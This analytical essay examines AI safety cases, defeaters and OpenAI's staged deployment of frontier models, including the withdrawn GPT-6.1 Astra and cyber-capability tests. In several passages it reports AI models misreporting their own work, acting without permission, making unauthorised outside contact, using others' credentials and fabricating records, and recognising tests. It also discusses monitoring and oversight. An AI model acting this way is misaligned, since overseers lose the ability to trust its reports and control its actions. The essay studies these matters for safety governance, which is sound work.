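# Using AI Models Whose Safety Cases Their Developers Have Not Accepted

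## What a safety case is and how acceptance can be withheld

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in nuclear power, aerospace and defence. Since 2024, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to do the same. Some of them also deploy models without a safety case that anyone in authority has accepted. Deployment can be internal, where the developer's own staff or systems use a model for real tasks, as distinct from training or testing it, or external, where people or organisations outside the company get access. Whether such use can be justified depends a good deal on what is missing, and "not accepted" covers several quite different situations.

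### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments give reasons for thinking that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence consists of the test results, expert judgements and other records that support the arguments. The scope states which model, safeguards and users the case covers. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million a year. The scope covers access for anyone with a free online account, while an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. It also includes a margin for later improvements in the model, and the developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

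The arguments in a safety case form a tree, with one claim at the top, the sub-claims that together should establish it below, and the evidence at the bottom. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works with a template whose top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two sub-claims are that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. In an inability argument like this one, the model is considered safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In a safeguards argument, the model may have the capability, and safety depends on the protections around it.

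The United Kingdom's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a series of accidents persuaded engineers that following fixed design rules did not make companies think through their own hazards. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics have long warned that a poor one gives false assurance. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies advanced AI, started a research programme on safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

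Feakins and colleagues think safety cases became narrower when they were applied to AI. In older industries, the case starts with the design and runs until the system is retired. The AI version tends to be an argument, made at deployment, that testing has found no serious problem. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. The criticism applies directly to internal use, since a model can be doing real work inside a company well before anyone writes a case for its release.

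### Defeaters and residual doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that the drone may meet unexpected turbulence higher up. Developers can answer a defeater by changing the system, finding better evidence or claiming less. Any doubt they cannot remove is called a residual doubt.

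Some doubts normally remain in a safety case, so a company needs a disciplined way to handle them. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) bases confidence in a case on the number and severity of the doubts, or "defeaters", that its authors have considered and dealt with. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), this method requires someone to accept any unresolved defeaters before the case is complete. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on the subject and call for a written record of the remaining risks and the reasons for dismissing any defeater. They found that current practice often leaves those reasons implicit, so a later reviewer cannot tell whether a doubt was weighed and accepted or never noticed.

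For AI, knowingly accepting a doubt can be harder than it sounds. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has yet imagined, so the cyber template by Barrett and colleagues relies on monitoring for novel attacks after release and taking the model offline within seven days. If the developer thinks this monitoring may be too slow, it can properly accept that doubt only by estimating how likely an unimagined attack is and how much damage it would do before anyone noticed. It lacks those figures because nobody has yet imagined the attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience in such cases, but they offer no method for making the estimates.

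### Who writes, who reviews and who accepts

Acceptance is the decision, by a person or body with the authority to make it, that a safety case is good enough to act on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards in separating this decision from risk analysis. Analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. Someone then judges the result against criteria for what is tolerable, so two executives who agree on every estimate can still disagree about acceptance.

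In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator accepts or rejects it. A regulator may both review and decide. In frontier AI, the author and the accepting authority are usually in the same company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI proposed having several senior managers review the safety case for each major training run, each with a veto. This would let more people withhold acceptance, but they would all be company employees.

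So far, outsiders have taken part as reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Apollo's task shows what the sub-claims of a real case might look like. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, Apollo will test the claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong testing does not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

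American state law has not made any regulator the accepting authority for internal use. The statutes in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use but set no minimum standard they must meet, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explained in July 2026.

### Four ways in which acceptance is withheld

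In the simplest situation, nobody has written a safety case. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, but these frameworks are policies for all of a company's models. A developer can follow its framework fully and still have no safety case, because a case must also explain why following the framework makes a particular model safe enough. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". Its guidelines covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Seven weeks later OpenAI described its outside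 assessments as "complementing our safety cases". It evidently had documents it called safety cases, but the phrase does not show whether they met the standard it had described as a goal.

A developer may also have a safety case, or the material for one, and find it insufficient. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). The example fits only loosely, because the account covers test results, with no mention of a formal safety case going before a committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said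 the model would not have been good for users.

OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base model, which suggests that a developer can accept a safety case for one use and refuse it for another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. An argument that holds for staff under close monitoring may not hold for millions of outside users. Transformer describes how OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it misbehaved, then later returned it to internal use with better safeguards. A partial acceptance is only as good as its description of the use it covers. Ziosi and colleagues stress that such a description has to include foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and they find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might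 misuse their systems.

Finally, the developer may accept a case that outside assessors, academics or its own safety staff reject. Unless the objectors hold a veto, the deployment can go ahead anyway. Staff objections do sometimes succeed. During internal testing, researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company agreed with them, so there was no lasting disagreement.

People often describe all of these situations by saying that the developer "does not endorse" the safety case. This is accurate when the developer has found its own case insufficient. When the developer has accepted a case for use by staff but not for public release, the phrase is true only of the public release. When nobody has written a case, it is trivially true because there is nothing to endorse, although the executives may be convinced on other grounds that the model is safe. It is false when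 the developer stands by a case that its critics reject. Anyone who objects to that deployment has to argue that the developer's judgement is mistaken, whereas in the other situations the developer's own position already contains a gap.

### Unproven safety and shown danger

Safety cases presume, as Buhl and colleagues put it, that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument to the contrary. This places the burden of proof on the developer. The presumption is a rule for deciding what to do when a system's safety is unknown, so refusing to accept a safety case is not a finding that the system is dangerous.

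*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) draws a finer distinction, between attacks on the evidence and attacks on the inference. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If testers watch it give such help, they have rebutted the claim. If they learn instead that the test questions were badly chosen, they have undercut the evidence for the claim, which may still be true.

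Barrett and colleagues apply this to the status of each claim in a safety case. Some sustained defeaters make a claim false, while others only make it "unsupported". A claim also stays unsupported if a defeater is not resolved either way. The unsupported status passes up the tree to the top claim, so a safety case can fail without any evidence that the system would hurt anyone.

Real decisions have involved both unsupported safety claims and evidence of a fault. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The claim that the models lacked this ability was no longer supported, but nobody had shown it to be false. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's testers saw the deception and overstepping themselves, which is evidence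 of a fault. An unsupported safety claim is still a reason for concern, since the test that would refute it may not exist yet.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to release a model to the public. Its safety case depends on four claims all being true, and its reviewers assign a number to their doubt about each one. The company then considers a narrower use, in which a small team of its own staff works with the model and a person checks every action before it takes effect.

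| Claim | Doubt for public release | Doubt for the narrower staff use |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measured the model's abilities correctly | 5% | 5% |
| The model behaves in use as it did in testing | 10% | 10% |
| Monitoring catches harmful actions in time | 10% | 2% |
| The safeguards withstand outsiders who try to defeat them | 20% | not needed |
| Sum of the doubts | 45% | 17% |
| Confidence in the whole argument | at least 55% | at least 83% |

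The last row uses what Assurance 2.0 calls the sum of doubts. The chance that at least one of several claims is false cannot exceed the sum of the chances that each is false, so confidence for the public release is at least 100 − 45 = 55 percent. Barrett and colleagues list independence between the claims among the assumptions of this method, but the bound holds without it. If the four doubts are independent, confidence is the product 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 62 percent. If they overlap because a single hidden flaw would make several claims false, confidence can be higher, up to the 80 percent of the weakest claim.

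If the company's decision body requires at least 80 percent, it would refuse the public release and accept the staff use, although the model is the same and the evidence is largely the same. However, a narrower use can require claims that the wider one did not. If the staff let the model write code for the company's own research systems, the case must also claim that the model does not tamper with them, and a doubt of 15 percent about that would reduce the lower bound from 83 to 68 percent. High overall confidence is also difficult to achieve. For a fragment of a real template with seven components, Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95 percent confidence overall requires about 99.3 percent in each component, a level they expect to be very hard to reach for judgements about the future. The 80 percent threshold in this example is arbitrary, because no engineering standard sets how much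 assurance is enough for frontier AI developers.

These percentages measure confidence in the safety case's claims, not the probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right nineteen times in twenty. The 95 percent describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather. In the invented case, 20 percent doubt about the safeguards means that a determined outsider may well get past them. For harm to follow, such an outsider must also make the attempt, get something dangerous out of the model and use it. High confidence does not by itself make a model safe enough to release, either. A company could be 99 percent confident that its model has less than a one in ten chance a year of causing a disaster, and no sensible board would release it.

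## Using a model inside the company before it is fit for release

The invented company above refused to release its model but still let a small team of its own staff work with it. Real developers do the same. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, recounts that Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and that the public still had no access to it four months later. A company can consistently judge a model unfit for release and still use it internally, and for some kinds of danger the case for doing so is strong.

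### Why staff use can be acceptable when release is not

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so a narrower use needs only a narrower claim. Buhl and colleagues write that deployment comes in many types and degrees, including applying a system to certain real-world tasks. A company can therefore be right to judge a model safe enough for its engineers but too risky for everyone else.

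Much of what the narrower claim leaves out is deliberate misuse, which some users will attempt once a model is public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI has AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and attempts to copy its models illicitly. Employees are much easier to oversee because the company knows who they are, can limit what each of them does with the model, and can question them when something goes wrong. Some doubt about misuse remains, since an employee can still turn malicious or lose control of an account.

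The company can also withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing staff access to a model built for long-running tasks, after limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. Withdrawing a public product is harder, because customers will have built their own work around it. But withdrawal only prevents harm that has not happened yet, and somebody has to decide on it. When a model in training made unauthorised contact with an outside service in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within fifteen minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI now has a control that halts a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds, counted from when someone gives the order.

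Staff use also produces evidence that tests do not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so testers rely on proxies, and a capable model may recognise a test and act as it thinks the tester wants. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is for, which it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is checking. A test can evidently make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Models that scored higher on the test still tended to behave better in practice, so the test remained somewhat useful for comparing them.

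The same post lists several limits of this evidence. OpenAI's internal use reflects the habits of its researchers, so findings may not carry over to other settings. Monitors may miss misbehaviour, rare failures can take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks a bad action also hides what the model would have done next. OpenAI also has two substitutes for internal use. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates tool responses. It also gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. With either substitute, a model may notice that the setting is artificial. Even so, a company that justifies staff use by the evidence it yields should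 be able to say what the company could not have learned from a simulation.

These reasons all apply more strongly to misuse than to misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Restricting a model to employees excludes most of the people who would try to use it to cause harm. It does much less to prevent a model from exceeding its instructions, which can happen even when the model is working for an honest engineer. The engineer's account may also have access to systems that the public cannot reach.

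### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it handles this. The scheme combines four kinds of protection: alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend), isolation (limiting the files, tools and networks it can reach), safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring, with people ready to intervene. If one fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. The balance between them changes from stage to stage, as this summary by 日本時事新聞 shows.

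| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | What OpenAI requires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | No earlier stage |
| Internal deployment | Employees do their ordinary work with it, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model; a safety review |
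| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers, investigation after the event | More alignment and safety evaluations; outside testing for the most capable models; a safety review |

A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI regards the step from research to internal deployment as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before that step, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past work in Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. It applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to employees as to public users. Employees who use Codex must generally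 also run a check that refers risky-looking operations back to them. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage, and watches especially for data leaving the company.

OpenAI says that in the research stage it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps models isolated. But at the next stage it removes much of the isolation and relies more on alignment. OpenAI's defence is that it never relies on alignment alone, because it tests models first and continues to monitor them. This defence is reasonable but limited, because the argument for staff use then depends on the tests and monitoring catching problems that isolation would have contained.

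OpenAI also separates research from internal deployment by whether the model is isolated, whatever the work is for. The research stage covers using models as well as training and testing them. In one such use, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI set ten thousand agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Most people would call that practical work, but a model can do it before passing the review for internal deployment, as long as it stays inside the isolated systems. OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls at this stage: the models have not finished the safety training and reviews that release requires, research sometimes uses larger configurations than the public does, and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. The first two apply equally to a model solving a real problem.

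### Safety cases as a goal

A model can pass the review at each stage without having a safety case. In its post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that this documentation would "ideally" reach the level of a safety case. OpenAI thereby conceded that the documents it was using at the time fell short of that level.

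OpenAI says that AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigating incidents in which a model misbehaved, and it was still writing a framework to codify them. The guidelines concern training, so we cannot judge from them how good the documents for staff use were. It would be odd if those were much better, though, since the company had said the stricter requirement should begin with training.

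OpenAI has made progress since then, but it is hard to measure how much. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November OpenAI had a safety case process that required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that the company accepted slower releases as a result. OpenAI has also promised "safety case documentation" to Transluce, one of its outside assessors, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. In a later post, OpenAI says it plans to make its automated auditing "a core source of evidence for our safety cases", which suggests that it was still developing the evidence for those cases.

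A defender of staff use could argue that if a good safety case needs evidence from real work, a company that forbids all real work with a model until it has a good safety case may never be able to write one. This is a fair point, but it does not excuse the company from writing down its doubts. OpenAI could record which doubts it accepts when it gives employees a model, and why, well before its safety cases can meet the standards of the nuclear industry.

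### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October, inside ChatGPT and Codex. The model wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks with less human help, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal. But besides the dishonesty and overstepping already described, it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

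The overstepping seems to be linked to the model's improvement at finishing tasks. Digital Trends notes that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete. A model that keeps working past obstacles will sometimes bypass one that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

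Jain also came closer than anyone else at the company to stating the principle behind staff use. Jain told CNBC, in a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". This seems to mean that the bar for employees is lower, but Jain did not say what it is.

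Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described the fault differently. He told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The difference matters for internal use. A model that refuses too little is mainly dangerous when people make harmful requests, and a company can largely prevent that by limiting access to trusted staff. The dishonesty and overstepping that Jain described would still be a risk when trusted staff used the model in the company's own systems.

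Nobody has publicly reported whether OpenAI's employees used GPT-6.1 Astra for real work, either before or after the decision not to release it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models because of the unauthorised outside contact mentioned earlier, which involved a different model. InfoCity adds that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff may therefore have continued using it, but the exemption could equally mean that its training had already finished. OpenAI's refusal to release the model is documented, but its continued internal use is only a possibility.

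If staff kept it, the argument from a narrower claim would have been at its weakest, because a person who supervises an AI agent relies partly on the agent's report of what it did, and this model's reports were less reliable than its predecessor's. Monitors that record actions directly would help, as would restricting the model to tasks whose results are easy to check.

OpenAI plans to train later models from the same base, and for these it will look for the root cause of the faults and apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but does not connect it to the abandoned version. Finding and correcting the faults requires people to run the faulty model and study it. This is research, and it is much easier to justify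 than letting the same model edit the company's code.

### The company as judge of its own exception

OpenAI sets the boundaries of its stages, carries out the reviews between them and approves the results itself. Critics can object that a company that wants the model for its own research is granting itself an exception. OpenAI also controls which incidents it discloses. Any employee can propose disclosing one, but an internal advisory group settles disagreements about publication, according to 日本時事新聞.

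Some people think the company's judgement is already compromised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they feared executives might put commercial interests first. Neither the allegation, which OpenAI may contest in court, nor the employees' fear shows that a particular review went wrong.

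Duff Gordon offered MPs the cancelled release as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is evidence, since the company gave up a launch planned for the following month, but the public was bound to notice that decision. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff in July is better evidence, because the company interrupted its own work. Outsiders know about the withdrawal only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

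OpenAI's four outside assessors could eventually give a more independent answer, since their first assignments cover training and internal use. Apollo Research, for example, plans to publish a report on internal deployment. But thezvi points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that Transluce cannot publish its results on models that exist only inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read the company's Slack. A model deployed internally can access Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors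 may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

These arrangements weaken the objection but do not answer it. An assessor who studies internal use after it has begun can find out whether the company's judgement was poor, but the company will still have made that judgement alone. To prevent that, someone outside the company would have to see the argument for staff use before staff got the model.

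### The gap between internal and public models

Keeping a model inside the company also carries risks that a safety case for staff use can easily miss. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's account of the reporting, employees said that the next models outperform any released model in mathematics, science and AI research, that they have been harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate its risks.

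AI Futures Notes argues that holding back releases while internal use continues can make matters worse. A developer uses its newest AI to do AI research, and that AI helps build a more capable successor. If the first system has unintended goals, it can influence the successor's goals. By the time the company checks the successor for public release, the successor may be good enough at appearing safe to pass, and the company will be under pressure from competitors and eager customers to release it. A check at release then comes too late, because the important decision was to let the earlier system do the research.

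A long delay has other drawbacks, according to the post. The public and governments learn what AI can do only after it has been doing it for months. A small group has abilities that nobody else has. Outside safety researchers lack the best tools and the best systems to study. Giving a few selected partners access recovers some of the benefits of release, but the post's guess is that most are lost.

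The post acknowledges several arguments for delaying release. Delay probably reduces the near-term risk that people will misuse a model for biological or cyber attacks, although the effect over several years is less clear. Public models also help competitors with their own AI research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest disadvantage of releasing them. Delaying release may even be a useful step towards delaying internal use. The post still tentatively concludes that a company should not hold back a release unless it also slows its development and internal deployment. It favours companies releasing models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research in-house.

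The post grants that using a model internally may help a company judge the model's alignment, but favors trying it first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. Employees could learn a good deal about a model's honesty by having it plan meetings or draft reports, where a mistake would do little harm.

The argument's strength depends on whether a flawed model can pass its flaws to its successor. The post supports this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI system builds a misaligned successor, and offers no real case. There is much better evidence that a gap exists, from what employees told Axios. GPT-6.1 Astra is also a difficult example for anyone who wants faster release, because an October launch would have given ChatGPT's users a model that acted without permission. The post's own advice for such a model would be to hold back internal use as well.

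A safety case for staff use should therefore cover whether the model may help build other models and, if so, give the reasons to think it will not corrupt them. Axios reports that people at the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models in-house or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Only stopping the training would keep the gap from growing.

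## Deploying when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A developer can release a model without showing that it is harmless if it replaces the inability argument, which claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability, with a safeguards argument. The UK AI Security Institute published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks in November 2024 and an example of a safeguards argument against misuse in May 2025. Developers were making the same change in practice because their tests no longer gave clear reassurance. In this position, a developer claims neither that its model has a dangerous capability nor that it lacks one, but releases the model with the protections it would use if it had one.

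### The argument step by step

The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Its tests can no longer show that the model is well below that threshold, perhaps because the model scored too close to it or because the test has become too easy to tell capable models apart. The developer therefore assumes that the model is over the threshold and argues that its protections make harm unlikely anyway. The model refuses dangerous requests, other systems block what it fails to refuse, staff ban suspicious accounts, and security measures stop thieves from copying the model and running it without protections. If the people with authority accept this argument, the developer can release the model.

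When a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, its safety case is weaker because it depends on the safeguards alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see a 10 percent chance that a model could help someone cause a disaster and a 20 percent chance that a determined attacker could get past its safeguards. If the two are independent, there is a 2 percent chance that both are true. Once the developer has to assume that the model is capable, that chance rises to 20 percent, even though the safeguards have not changed.

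Managers who privately believe that the model is not dangerous may accept weaker safeguards than they would for a model known to be dangerous. They would then be relying on the inability argument again, without the evidence for it.

### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which defend against sophisticated attackers other than governments, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic could apply the protections quickly because, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun work on them while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

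Anthropic still needed an inability argument for Level 4, and said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed that level's protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had not publicly defined Level 4, although in 2023 it had promised to do so by the time it reached Level 3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels work. Even if that is right, outsiders cannot easily judge whether a model needs a standard that the company has not described.

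OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which uses a web browser and other software on the user's behalf, in July 2025. In June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out extra safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, the lower of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. At launch, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as having reached the High threshold.

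An outside test of the product showed how layers of protection can fail together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in it. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a combined attack that worked about half the time. The flaws endangered users' accounts and computers and had nothing to do with biology, but safeguards arguments about biology also rely on several layers, each meant to make up for weaknesses in the others.

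In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because the company could not rule the capability out. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards at each launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training.

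On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The test showed that Astra had an ability that previously could not be ruled out.

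OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities available only to a small group of testers. The Preparedness Framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decided that they did, relying on an internal report. The public summary of that report sensibly leaves out details useful to attackers, but outsiders therefore cannot check the full argument for the release.

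OpenAI remains unsure about Astra's capabilities in biology. Four of its tests measure whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work. Astra declines to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
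| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds the threshold on two tests using its plain score and on three using its adjusted score. However, OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may now be too easy to be informative. It therefore treats Astra as High "precautionarily" and says laboratory studies may change the conclusion. It also relies on an inability argument for the Critical level in biology, because Astra scored below the threshold on all four of its tests. OpenAI says three of those four thresholds are difficult to set.

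### Outside tests of Astra

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra before release on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. On ten longer attack scenarios, Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent for Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These failures seem slightly at odds with OpenAI's browser result, although OpenAI's experts ran the model for much longer than most tests do.

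AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional research company with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken control of the company's research systems in all 11 runs that finished. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

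The test had several limitations. An error in the set-up let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

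OpenAI could no longer argue that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the dangerous capability, and its response relied on safeguards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model had been on sale to the public for two weeks when AISI published its results. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had stricter protections, and that it vets anyone who wants wider access.

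### How strong the safeguards are

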